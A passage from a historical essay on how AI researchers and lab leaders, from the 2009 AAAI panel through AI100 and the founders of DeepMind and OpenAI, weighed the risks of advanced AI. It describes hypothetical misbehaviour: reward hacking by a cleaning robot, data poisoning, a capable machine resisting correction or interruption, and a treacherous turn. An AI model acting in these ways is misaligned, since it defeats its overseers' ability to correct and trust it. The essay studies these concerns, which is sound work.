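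LeCun seems to have at least partly meant this, since he repeated it later in a question-and-answer session on Quora. He said there that a tiger, a shark or a virus can kill a more intelligent human, according to 311 Institute's *Rule the world and destroy humanity?*. He also said that an existential threat was not impossible, "but we would have to be very stupid to let that happen" (City A.M.'s *Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*). He knew that others thought people would have to be very smart to prevent it, and he disagreed.

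That is probably the clearest statement of his disagreement with Stuart Russell. LeCun thought ordinary competent engineering would produce a safe machine, and that a disaster would take a series of blunders. Russell thought a single omission from the objective could cause one, even if the machine had no malice or wish to dominate.

### Limits on self-improvement

Littman argued against the intelligence explosion in an article for Live Science on 28 January 2015, about two weeks after the open letter appeared (Littman, in *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future*). He retold Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a play in three acts. He agreed that the first act, in which computers and software steadily improve, was happening. He objected to the second, in which programs as clever as people rapidly improve themselves, because it "demonstrably violates what we know of computer science and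 natural intelligence". He called the third, in which a superintelligence outwits humanity, a "philosophical romp".

His first reason was that somebody has to build the faster computers. Computers had been getting exponentially faster since the 1950s, an observation known as Moore's law, but production costs had also risen exponentially, and ingenuity alone cannot remove them. Physical limits also restrict how quickly a transistor can work, and the technologies that might get around those limits were still speculative.

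Littman's more interesting reason came from the theory of computation. Some problems have solutions that are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, very hard to find. One example is fitting a large school's classes into a timetable without clashes. The hardest problems of this sort are "NP-complete", meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them. Computer scientists generally believe no such method exists. Littman wrote that most of the problems we associate with human intelligence belong to this class.

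Faster hardware does not help much with such problems. Suppose that the best method for a problem with *n* parts takes 2^*n* steps, and that a computer can handle at most 50 parts in a day. A computer a thousand times as fast can handle about 60, because each additional part doubles the work and ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand. A computer a million times as fast can handle about 70. A machine that kept redesigning its own hardware could therefore get enormously faster and still make slow progress on the problems that matter. Littman's own example, factoring large numbers, was a poor choice because nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete, but the argument does not depend on that example.

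When people solve hard problems, Littman said, "By and large, we cheat." We make a cartoonish mental model of the part of the world that interests us and reason within it. This is quick but inaccurate, and a more complete model is harder to use. He thought it logically impossible for a computer to simulate reality both accurately and faster than it happens, so a superintelligence could not foresee everything either. He did not explain why a machine couldn't cheat in the same way but do it better than people.

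Bart Selman, a Cornell professor, had similar doubts, although he had attended the Puerto Rico conference and contributed to both the open letter and its research agenda. He said that people who had worked in AI for 20 or 30 years understood the problem of scaling better than newcomers. He thought there were computational barriers, perhaps fundamental ones, to machines becoming great programmers or mathematicians, and a machine that improves its own code would presumably have to be a great programmer. He still thought that "a few people" should study the question (Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015)).

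Bengio objected on more practical grounds. He told Knight that machines do improve themselves, but "very, very slowly, and in very specialized ways", by working through millions of examples. He said the algorithms he worked with were nothing like viruses that program themselves.

Littman gave a broader reason in a later conversation (Kaufman, *Conversation with Michael Littman*). He thought it was a mistake to treat intelligence as a quantity like energy or gravity, and to assume that more computation would produce much more of it. Physicists understand energy and gravity well enough to work out what happens when more of either is concentrated in one place. Deep learning had also impressed him less since he started using it himself. When he tried to reproduce other people's results, he often found that they depended on many settings being in just the right range.

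### Brooks on how predictions go wrong

In September 2017 Brooks collected his objections in a long essay on seven mistakes people make when predicting the future of AI. Brooks (2017) began with the futurist Roy Amara's saying that we overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. He thought both halves probably applied to AI. He allowed that AI could eventually have large effects, but thought they would take much longer to arrive than people imagined.

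Part of Brooks's essay extends LeCun's point about curves. When Brooks ran his laboratory at MIT, he showed sponsors how much music storage a $400 iPod offered. It doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. By 2017 the same trend would have given about 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPod on sale had only 128. Growth had stopped because the device could already hold any reasonable person's music collection and customers no longer asked for more, not because of a physical limit. Brooks thought there was even less reason to expect exponential progress in AI, because deep learning was a single success that had taken thirty years and that nobody had seen coming. He thought more such successes might follow, but no law determined how often.

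Brooks was also frustrated when people in debates told him he didn't understand how powerful AGI would be. He compared them to Isaac Newton looking at an iPhone. Newton would have no idea how it worked, and so no idea what it couldn't do. He might guess that it could run forever without charging, or turn lead into gold. Similarly, Brooks argued, nobody knew how to build AGI, so its defenders could claim any power for it, and no evidence could count against them.

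Brooks argued that even a working superintelligence would have trouble getting anything done quickly. He regularly saw factory computers running a version of Windows from 1990. Brand-new factories used controllers that imitate the electrical relays of the 1960s, and changing how they worked took weeks of consultants and rewiring. He thought a machine that seized the world's resources to make paper clips was a "nutty fantasy", because people would be in the loop "worrying about physical wiring for decades to come". He also argued that such a machine would not arrive in a world like that of 2017. People would build grumpy machines, then belligerent ones, long before a murderous superintelligence, and would adjust along the way.

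Most of the dismissive statements of the period were about evil or conscious robots, but Brooks's essay also argues against concerns about value misalignment. He quoted Russell's passage about the paper-clip machine without naming him, and replied that no such program could exist. Like Steven Pinker, he thought that a machine clever enough to subvert human society would understand the people who had set its goals. He also doubted Russell's hope for proofs that a machine's goals match ours. He argued that large teams working for years could not prove that a 1,000-line program was safe from hackers, so there was little chance of proving much about a large AI system. He added that people had lived for thousands of years with horses, which are strong and have desires of their own, and "we had not a single theorem about horses".

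### Nearer problems

Ng worried mainly about jobs. In January 2015 he told an audience in San Francisco that talk of an apocalyptic superintelligence was "a distraction from the conversation about…serious issues" (McMillan 2015, *AI Won’t End the World, But It Might Take Your Job*). The share of Americans working on farms had taken about 200 years to fall from 90 percent to about 2 percent. AI might bring a comparable change much faster, and Ng said retraining had always been difficult for the education system. He pointed to America's 3.5 million truck drivers, whose work might be affected if anyone managed to build self-driving vehicles.

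He went further in another interview that year, excerpted by the blogger Bailey, saying it concerned him when AI researchers themselves "whitewash" the issue of jobs by pretending that the problem is killer robots. In March 2017 he told a Stanford audience that Silicon Valley should own up to the jobs it would destroy, and that governments should pay unemployed people to study (Lynch 2017). On this account, fear of superintelligence was convenient for the industry because it drew attention away from the job losses companies were about to cause and toward a harm nobody would have to answer for.

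Bengio worried more about misuse. He named "bad military uses", manipulation through very clever advertising, and lost jobs. He told Knight that society needed a collective response instead of leaving matters to the law of the jungle. Littman's concerns included trading programs that crash the economy and power grids that overreact to fluctuations and cut off electricity to many people. He also mentioned biases in universities and industry that kept members of under-represented minorities from helping to steer the technology.

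Etzioni thought the loss of AI's benefits was a neglected harm. He wrote that if unjustified fears led people to constrain AI, they could lose advances that might save lives (UW CSE's *It’s Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014)). Restrictions seemed especially premature to him because software at the time could not pass a science test for nine- and ten-year-olds.

The six disagreed about how serious these nearer problems were. Brooks, in his 2017 essay, was as scornful about forecasts of mass unemployment as about superintelligence. One forecast was that robots would replace 95 percent of America's grounds and maintenance workers within 10 to 20 years, and Brooks wrote that no robots were then doing that work. LeCun expected AI to destroy some jobs and create others, as cars and computers had done. Ng is unlikely to have accepted either view, since job losses were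 his main reason for calling talk of superintelligence a distraction.

### How the six differed

They differed most on what anyone should do about the long-term risk.

| | How far off | What to do about it now | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Malevolent AI: "most likely, centuries" | Nothing; worrying is "an immense waste of time" | Robohub |
| Ng | AI that turns evil: perhaps hundreds or thousands of years | Nothing; he saw no productive way to work on it | Splinter |
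| Littman | Human-level AI: many breakthroughs away | No productive work is possible yet | Kaufman |
| Etzioni | "Full" AI: almost certainly not within 25 years | Don't let fear constrain research | *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* |
| LeCun | Any risk of a takeover: at least a few decades | Think about precautions, without urgency | Muehlhauser |
| Bengio | Gave no date | Discuss it | Knight |

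The time estimates are the weakest part of the case. Brooks cited a review of 95 predictions about human-level AI, which found that experts had done no better than anyone else. He concluded that people "just guess", but in the same essay he guessed that it would take centuries. Etzioni wrote that full AI within 25 years was far less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. Asteroids like the one that killed the dinosaurs arrive roughly once in a hundred million years, so the chance of human-level AI by 2039 would be less than one in four million. He probably didn't mean this literally. LeCun admitted that nobody knew how to reach human-level AI, yet in April 2017 he said that it was still decades away (Castellanos 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*).

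Ng's and Littman's arguments did not depend on when superintelligence would arrive. Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars was mainly about whether there was anything useful to do yet, and Littman made the same point about research methods. He told Kaufman that people working on AI risk were drawing mutually consistent conclusions that nobody could test against the world. Yet he was working on how to specify what people want from a machine, which is close to the problem that Russell wanted the field to solve. Littman valued this work because it would help with existing machines. He did not think it would make a future superintelligence safer, because nobody knew what one would look like.

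Etzioni had also addressed the subject before, in a 1994 paper he co-wrote on the long-term safety of AI, according to a post titled *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*. He was willing to regulate AI, as long as the rules covered its uses. Brooks praised him for proposing this in the New York Times in September 2017 and contrasted his proposal with calls to regulate research.

LeCun and Bengio held views much closer to those of the people they criticised. LeCun told the BBC that he did not stand with Musk and Hawking, but also that any powerful technology can be very dangerous, "so we have to think about what we are doing". In a 2014 online question-and-answer session, he had said that people should take the existential risk from machines very seriously, but that machines were still very far from posing it, so there was time to deal with the problem. When Knight asked Bengio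 whether it was still important to consider the eventual consequences of AI now, he replied, "Absolutely. We ought to be talking about these things." He then said that misuse worried him more than computers taking over the world.

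## The AAAI leadership's turn to reliability, misuse and human control

Like Bengio, Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz put nearer harms first, but they also set out what researchers should do about each risk. Dietterich, a professor at Oregon State University, was president of AAAI in 2015. Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, had been its president in 2008 and 2009. They thought AI could do serious harm long before it was very intelligent, through ordinary bugs, criminal attacks, badly worded instructions and confused handovers between machines and people. They doubted that AI would ever threaten humanity, but they wanted researchers to study the possibility.

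### The 2008–09 panel

Horvitz had raised the question with his colleagues six years before Musk and Hawking made it famous. As AAAI president, he set up a panel on long-term AI futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI asked the panel to report on "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Dietterich, Etzioni, Ng and McAllester. They discussed the subject by email and phone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast.

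Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised the results that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The members were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They wanted to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and to move attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". But they also thought that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some of them wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that technical work could clarify how likely one was. The panel was therefore ready to reassure the public before anybody had done that work. Its scepticism may not have been unanimous, since McAllester made his forecast about self-improving machines in the same year.

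The rest of the panel's work looks more like what Dietterich and Horvitz wrote in 2015. A second group discussed privacy, smooth transfers of control between machines and people, and programs that can explain their reasoning. It also worried that criminals or hostile governments would build malware that learns about its victims, although Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case. A third group considered who would be liable when an autonomous system made a serious mistake. In July 2009, Dietterich and five other members presented the panel's discussions at IJCAI, an international AI conference in Pasadena.

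The panel chose Asilomar partly to allude to the biologists' 1975 meeting there, which Russell also cited, but Horvitz and Selman were careful not to overstate the similarity. Biologists had suddenly gained a new ability to alter genes, while AI had made "relatively graceful" progress, which many of its own researchers found disappointing.

In slides for a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had felt no great urgency in 2009, and that warnings from outside the field had seemed alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning programs, assuming that someone else would supply the perception. Stanley, Stanford's 2005 robot car, had driven more or less blind. Selman expected large gains from combining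 the new perception with the old techniques. He added that researchers still had no consensus on what to do about it.

### The two texts of 2015

Dietterich and Horvitz published their first joint response to claims of AI risk on 26 January 2015, during AAAI's annual meeting in Austin, Texas. Both had just signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter. *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) begins with route planners, speech recognition and hospital software before turning to the risks. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, now titled *(misleading title removed)*, quotes the passages that caused an argument.

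In October, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) published a revised version, *Rise of Concerns about AI*, in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. It reused much of the January wording, so the changes are easy to see.

| | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Listed risks | Programming errors, cyberattacks, literal obedience (the "Sorcerer's Apprentice") | The same three, plus shared control and economic effects |
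| Doomsday scenarios | "belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact" | Sentence removed; loss of control needs study |
| Superintelligence and literal obedience | Out-of-control superintelligence is a case of bad instructions | "Many" such scenarios are |
| The car told to hurry | Drives at 300 mph and runs over pedestrians | Drives at 125 mph and puts people at risk |
| Pilots taking over from autopilots | An example, but not a listed risk | The main example of the fourth risk |

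The second row shows the important change. In January the science-fiction sentence came just before a call for more work on the three listed risks. By October the authors had dropped that sentence and wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control "via any pathway", even if they judged the risk to be "very small and far in the future". They asked for deeper study of whether superintelligence, or anything else, could lead to "even temporary losses of control", and said that if the risk proved significant, researchers would have to develop safety practices to reduce it.

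The October text was weaker on safety assurance. The January text said that nobody should put AI in control of potentially dangerous systems without a high degree of assurance that it would behave safely. The closest equivalent in October required only confidence that a system making high-stakes decisions could survive a large cyberattack.

Dietterich and Horvitz did not explain why they had dropped the sentence, and there is little sign that either had changed his mind. Horvitz had taken the October position a year earlier. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, his plan for the study, Horvitz (2014) made loss of control one of 18 topics and wrote that "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted." He thought research could help by showing either that the feared outcomes were infeasible or how to make them less likely. He also feared that public anxiety might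 slow useful research. Hospitals were not using AI methods that already worked, and he thought people were dying as a result.

Dietterich sounded more dismissive when he spoke alone. In March 2015 he welcomed Musk's $10 million for safety research but said that the realistic dangers were mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks (Stauth, 2015, *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy*). In a video accompanying the October article, he told Communications of the ACM that AI researchers were used to hearing that computers were stupid and that their work would never succeed, but that people were suddenly telling them computers were becoming too clever.

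The January sentence was therefore probably meant as reassurance, and the authors later decided against it. The October article is a better guide to what they believed, and it commits them to less than either side of the public argument would have liked.

### The five risks

The first risk was bugs. Programmers already knew how to make software very reliable when it mattered, as in autopilots and spacecraft, and Dietterich and Horvitz wanted AI developers to test their systems as thoroughly. Machine learning makes this harder. An engineer can check an ordinary program rule by rule, but a trained network's behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical settings that no person chose. The system will also be used in situations that nobody anticipated. In the video, Dietterich gave the example of a program that has to recommend treatment for a patient with a new disease. One proposed safeguard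 was a second layer of software that monitors the first and intervenes or raises the alarm when its behaviour departs from the designer's intentions.

The second risk Dietterich and Horvitz discussed was cyberattacks. AI programs are as open to attack as any other software, but they also give attackers new places to interfere. An attacker can tamper with the training data to change what a system learns, without touching the finished program, or alter the trade-offs in its objective to change what it tries to do. Dietterich and Horvitz also expected AI to help defenders, for example by learning to recognise malware.

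The third risk was named after the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Dietterich and Horvitz imagined a passenger telling a self-driving car to "get us to the airport as quickly as possible!" A car that took this literally would drive at 125 mph and endanger everyone nearby. The passenger didn't mention the speed limit or pedestrians because any human driver would know to consider them. They concluded that a machine has to work out what people intend, consider whether most people would find the requested behaviour reasonable, and stop to "ask for directions" when it isn't sure.

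The fourth risk was shared control, which Horvitz had worked on since the 1990s. He and Dietterich were enthusiastic about people and machines working together. Players of the online game Foldit had helped to solve the structure of a viral protein in three weeks, and an AI system could sort through huge numbers of galaxies and call in a human astronomer when needed. But control sometimes has to pass between machine and person in seconds, and a person who has not been paying close attention doesn't know enough to take over well.

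Dietterich and Horvitz used the example of China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot kept the wings roughly level while the aircraft slowed, so the crew did not see how serious the problem was. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the plane rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. A driver who looks up from a phone to take over a partly automated car has even less time, since at 70 mph the car covers about 500 feet in five seconds. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted the machine to predict when it would need help and to give the person the necessary information beforehand.

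The fifth risk was economic. In the United States, output per person had grown faster than the median wage, and Dietterich and Horvitz thought automation was at least partly responsible. Dietterich also asked in the video whether a very small part of the population would own the AI systems and take all the profit. The two said that computer scientists could not answer this alone and would need economists and political scientists. They said computer scientists were already working on the other four risks.

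### Is superintelligence only a harder case of literal obedience?

The claim that many superintelligence scenarios are "variations on this theme" of literal obedience is largely convincing. Russell's robot vacuum cleaner, the paper-clip machine and the car on its way to the airport all do what somebody asked rather than what that person wanted. The proposed remedy is also close to Russell's, since both depend on a machine that infers people's intentions and asks when it is uncertain. A researcher who thought superintelligence was nonsense could work on this problem to make self-driving cars safer, and the results might still be useful if the researcher was wrong about superintelligence. This made the long-term worry respectable as an engineering problem and gave people who disagreed about the distant future a reason to fund and do the same research.

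The LessWrong writer thought this comparison made the problem look too easy. AI programs lacked the common sense needed to know what most people would find reasonable, and they were notoriously bad at noticing when they had lost track of a situation. More importantly, Dietterich and Horvitz had not engaged with the idea that superintelligence makes the problem of control "qualitatively harder". The writer suspected that they did not really believe in superintelligence and were instead imagining an endless series of slightly better Siris.

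In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, the broom floods the house, but the sorcerer comes home and stops it. Similarly, a passenger can brake, and the manufacturer can correct the software before the next journey. But if a machine is more capable than any person, there is no one more capable to stop it, and it may also avoid correction as a means to its other goals. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that AI systems must be "always open for feedback", but they did not say how to get a very capable machine with the wrong objective to accept feedback, which is the hard part of the problem.

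Other readers defended Dietterich and Horvitz. One complained that the post had cut off a quotation just before the two called for more work, and the post's writer added the missing text and removed the original title. Another pointed out that Dietterich and Horvitz were listed second and third on the open letter, and read their statement as an attempt to calm the public while researchers got on with the work. A third replied that one phrase in the statement described an open problem that Nate Soares of MIRI had presented at an AAAI workshop Dietterich attended.

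In the most useful reply, a commenter argued that the extreme danger requires a machine that is vastly more intelligent than people, has goals unlike theirs, and becomes that intelligent quickly. The commenter thought the last condition was the most doubtful. If machines improve slowly, engineers will first see literal obedience go wrong in cars and household robots, and can improve their methods as they go. But the first serious failure after a sudden improvement could involve a machine that nobody can correct.

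Dietterich and Horvitz did not expect a sudden jump, partly because of what complexity theory implies about the limits of learning and reasoning. Dietterich joked that people seemed to think enough "smartonium" in one place would set off a chain reaction. Their comparison is much more convincing if they were right that progress would be gradual. Even then the comparison could fail, because engineers who watched a machine improve slowly would learn very little from its good behaviour if it was preparing Bostrom's treacherous turn.

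The October article also described a danger that depends more on a system's authority than on its intelligence. The authors imagined an autonomous system with access to machines that synthesise biological molecules, to a large part of the financial markets, to weapons, or to online markets where it could hire people. Such a system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". A simple precaution would be to give machines such access only under careful oversight, though this would work less well against a machine that is good at getting access for itself.

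### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz wanted work on the questions from 2009 to continue long-term. In early 2014 he proposed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, to Stanford University, and he and his wife Mary endowed it, according to GeekWire. A new panel of experts was to report every five years for a century. In his plan, Horvitz asked whether the feared loss of control was possible, how it might happen, and what research would make it less likely.

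The first panel mostly did not address those questions. Its 17 experts included Oren Etzioni, and five of them had served on the AAAI panel. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) examined eight areas of city life, including transport, healthcare, policing and entertainment. The panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", as quoted in a blog summary with the same title. It added that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", or was likely to in the near future.

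The word "imminent" is important in that sentence. According to an article on the site gotcha!, Russell agreed with the sentence in an email to a reporter. He had never said that superintelligence was close. He and Tegmark objected to a different claim, that superhuman robots were probably impossible. Tegmark called that claim "controversial" and said some AI researchers found it too pessimistic about the technology.

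The panel had also not studied the subject in any depth. Barbara Grosz chaired the committee that oversaw AI100, and Peter Stone chaired the panel. Their 2018 paper, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, explained that the report focused on specialised technologies instead of general intelligence, which they considered "much further from realization". The sentence about imminent threats is therefore a reasonable judgement about timing by people who knew the technology well. It is weak evidence about whether a later machine could be dangerous, and it does not answer the questions in Horvitz's plan.

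In July 2017, Horvitz called for conversations between people who disagreed about superintelligence. He suggested that they spell out how a bad outcome might happen, with help from engineers who knew about software verification, security and failsafe design. His list of nearer problems had grown to include biased programs that influence decisions in medicine and criminal justice, new forms of surveillance, and persuasion precisely targeted at individuals.

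AI100's third panel reported in November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired it, and its members included Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author, and Toby Walsh, who had called Musk's warnings alarmist in 2017 (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). One of the panel's main conclusions was that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Dietterich and Horvitz had used nearly the same comparison to science fiction in January 2015 to play the risks down.

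All five of their risks are now established research areas. Engineers test trained systems for robustness, meaning good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and security researchers study poisoned training data and other attacks on models. The 2026 panel named cybersecurity as a major area of risk, because people can misuse AI and because powerful systems might do harm themselves. Literal obedience is a central problem in AI alignment research. Economists closely follow the effects on work, and Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) lists Stanford's dashboards on AI and employment among its recent projects. Shared control is also a large field, but the problem has changed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have made substantial progress on AI agents that carry out longer tasks with less human oversight. A person who has to take over from such an agent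 may know even less about what has been happening than the crew of flight 006 did.

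## What the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI conceded

DeepMind and OpenAI had set out to build human-level AI, so their leaders could hardly dismiss it as science fiction. Most of them said in public that it could be dangerous, that the danger was a long way off, and that responsible developers could deal with it in the meantime. Emails released through Elon Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI show what some of them wrote in private.

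### DeepMind's three founders

Shane Legg had been worried the longest. He concluded in his doctoral thesis that a superintelligent machine would have almost absolute power, and that careful preparation might "avert disaster", as Slate Star Codex quotes it. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The following year an interviewer from the forum LessWrong asked him how likely it was that badly made AI would cause human extinction. Legg replied that humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but that it mattered a great deal whether this happened within a year of human-level AI or within a million years, according to NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. He guessed that the chance of it happening within a year was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said that nobody had a good estimate. He also called AI his number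 one risk for the century.

In the same interview, Legg gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028. He told TIME in 2023 that he had first made this forecast more than two decades earlier and had not changed his mind, so he presumably still believed it in 2015. He also brought up AGI and its risks with job applicants at DeepMind, partly to see how they reacted, and many found the subject "completely bonkers".

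The three founders were milder when they wrote together. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) said that everyone should think very seriously about the safety and ethics of AI. They added that human-level AI was not imminent and would take "a generation of talented researchers", which would give the field time to work on the "subtle safety and ethical questions". They did not mention extinction, and they linked the doomsday images in the press to Hollywood.

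Hassabis said much the same in interviews. In February 2015, around the time DeepMind published its Atari results, he told a news conference that "we're many, many decades away" from any technology people needed to worry about, but that it was good to start the conversation (quoted in TweakTown's *Google AI expert believes humans safe from AI dangers*). He told the BBC that there were "valid concerns" and that people should debate them decades ahead so the answers would be ready in time, according to City AM's *Demis Hassabis of Google’s DeepMind on AI*. In a Bloomberg interview, he again said full AI was many decades away, but thought it might arrive within his lifetime. He would be surprised if it took more than 100 years (Afflictor's *I’d Be Surprised If It Took More Than, Let’s Say, 100 Years*). These answers are compatible, since Hassabis was still in his thirties in 2015, but "many,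 many decades" sounds much more reassuring than "within our natural lifetimes".

Suleyman was more dismissive. At a machine-learning event in London in June 2015, he said that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" (Mizroch 2015, *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*). He described AI as a tool whose capabilities people limit, like a washing machine or a tractor. The comparison is odd, because his company was trying to build a machine that could learn almost any task. He also spent several minutes on slides about natural disasters, which he considered more urgent, according to Business Insider's *Google*.

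In the full quotation, Suleyman called spending time on "consciousness and robot rights" "preposterous". Mizroch goes somewhat further, opening the article by reporting that Google's researchers found talk of AI destroying everyone "preposterous". Suleyman still plainly disagreed with Legg, who had called AI the century's greatest risk.

### The ethics board

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they required Google to set up an ethics and safety board and barred it from using DeepMind's work for military or intelligence purposes. Hassabis said that year that the company was "still playing Atari games currently" but was on the first rungs of the ladder, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*.

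More than a year after the sale, Google had not said who was on the board. Suleyman would not tell reporters how Google chose the board's members or what powers they had. He said Google would make the board public "in due course", and that he had made the case for openness to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. "Fundamentally we remain a corporation", he added. Google knew how to run a public panel, because in 2014 it had set up one with named members and open meetings to advise on Europe's "right to be forgotten".

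Some details about DeepMind's safety board came out later. A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* quotes a passage about a board meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, heard DeepMind's plans there and then backed OpenAI, and Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google* that a confidential agreement would give the board control of any AGI DeepMind created. Neither company appears to have published a list of the board's members or any of its decisions.

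In October 2017 DeepMind opened a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, to study the social effects of AI, and named Nick Bostrom among its outside advisers. The unit did not replace the ethics board or explain what the board had done. The founders' insistence on a board is good evidence that they were worried, because they could have used their bargaining power to ask for something else. But outsiders could not tell whether the board made anyone safer.

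### Altman's warning and OpenAI's announcement

Sam Altman began with a much stronger warning. In early 2015 he ran Y Combinator, a start-up investment firm. He was not an AI researcher, though he had studied in Stanford's AI laboratory. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. His argument was close to that of Bostrom, whose book he recommended. He also remembered from Stanford that programs often reach their goals in unexpected ways.

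Altman also thought that progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical". He called it a double exponential, because hardware and human-written programs were improving exponentially and self-improving software would do so too. This doesn't quite follow, because if hardware and software each double every year, the combination quadruples every year, which is only a faster exponential. In a double exponential the growth rate keeps rising, as in 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, where each number is the square of the one before. AI would progress like this only if each improvement made the next one come faster, which is what sceptics of the intelligence explosion doubted.

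He described the view that superhuman machines would be very dangerous but were certainly far away as "sloppy, dangerous thinking", although he too expected them to be decades off. In a second post he asked governments to regulate their development. Regulators would monitor the leading companies and could require self-improving software to wait for human approval before each new version. He wanted rules against deliberate misuse and what he called the "accident" case, in which somebody builds a superhuman machine and it acts unpredictably.

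That June, Altman told a conference that AI would probably destroy the world, but that people would build "great companies" before it did (Galef 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*). He also said that if he were President Obama, he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email of 25 May in which Altman had already proposed a new AI laboratory to Musk. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

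OpenAI's founders had toned the warning down by the time the laboratory opened in December. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director, announced the opening in a post (OpenAI, 2015). Sutskever was the only leading AI scientist among OpenAI's three main leaders. They wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly", just as hard to imagine how much it could help, and hard to predict when it would arrive. The post does not mention extinction, superintelligence or regulation.

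It does say that AI should be distributed as broadly and evenly as possible. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the wording the next day as "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". The original wording matters because wide distribution was supposed to be a safety measure. Brockman wrote in an answer he drafted for a Wired fact-checker in March 2016 that if many AI agents had about the same abilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. He added that OpenAI did not claim to have all the answers.

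### Calling the problem "accidents"

In June 2016 researchers from Google and OpenAI joined academics in writing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, which was then a separate group from DeepMind, John Schulman at OpenAI, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford. Altman had singled out Amodei for thanks in his posts the year before. The paper defines an accident as a case where a system that people built for some task produces harmful results they did not intend. It illustrates five research problems with a cleaning robot:

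- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: it gets its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its vision.
- Limited supervision: its owner can't check every decision about what to throw away.
- Unsafe exploration: it tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Unfamiliar conditions: habits that were safe in an office are dangerous in a factory.

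In its first two problems, the paper concedes a central part of the argument for AI risk, that a machine can do harm by pursuing exactly the objective it was given. It attributes side effects to what the objective leaves out, much as Stuart Russell did. It presents this as a difficulty with existing methods that would matter more as systems became more capable.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) deliberately left out the rest of the argument. It said that researchers could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which could make the discussion too speculative. It gave no estimate of when human-level AI might arrive, and did not address whether a capable machine would resist correction. Altman had used "accident" for a superhuman machine that got out of control, but the paper mostly used it for minor mishaps such as a broken vase. This milder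 usage let researchers who thought Bostrom was wrong work on the same problems as those who agreed with him, but a reader could finish the paper without learning that some people thought accidents of this kind might kill everyone.

DeepMind dealt more directly with whether a machine might resist being stopped. In 2016 its researcher Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, published *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They imagined a robot that earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it in. It loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors, and a cleverer machine might learn to stop people from interrupting it.

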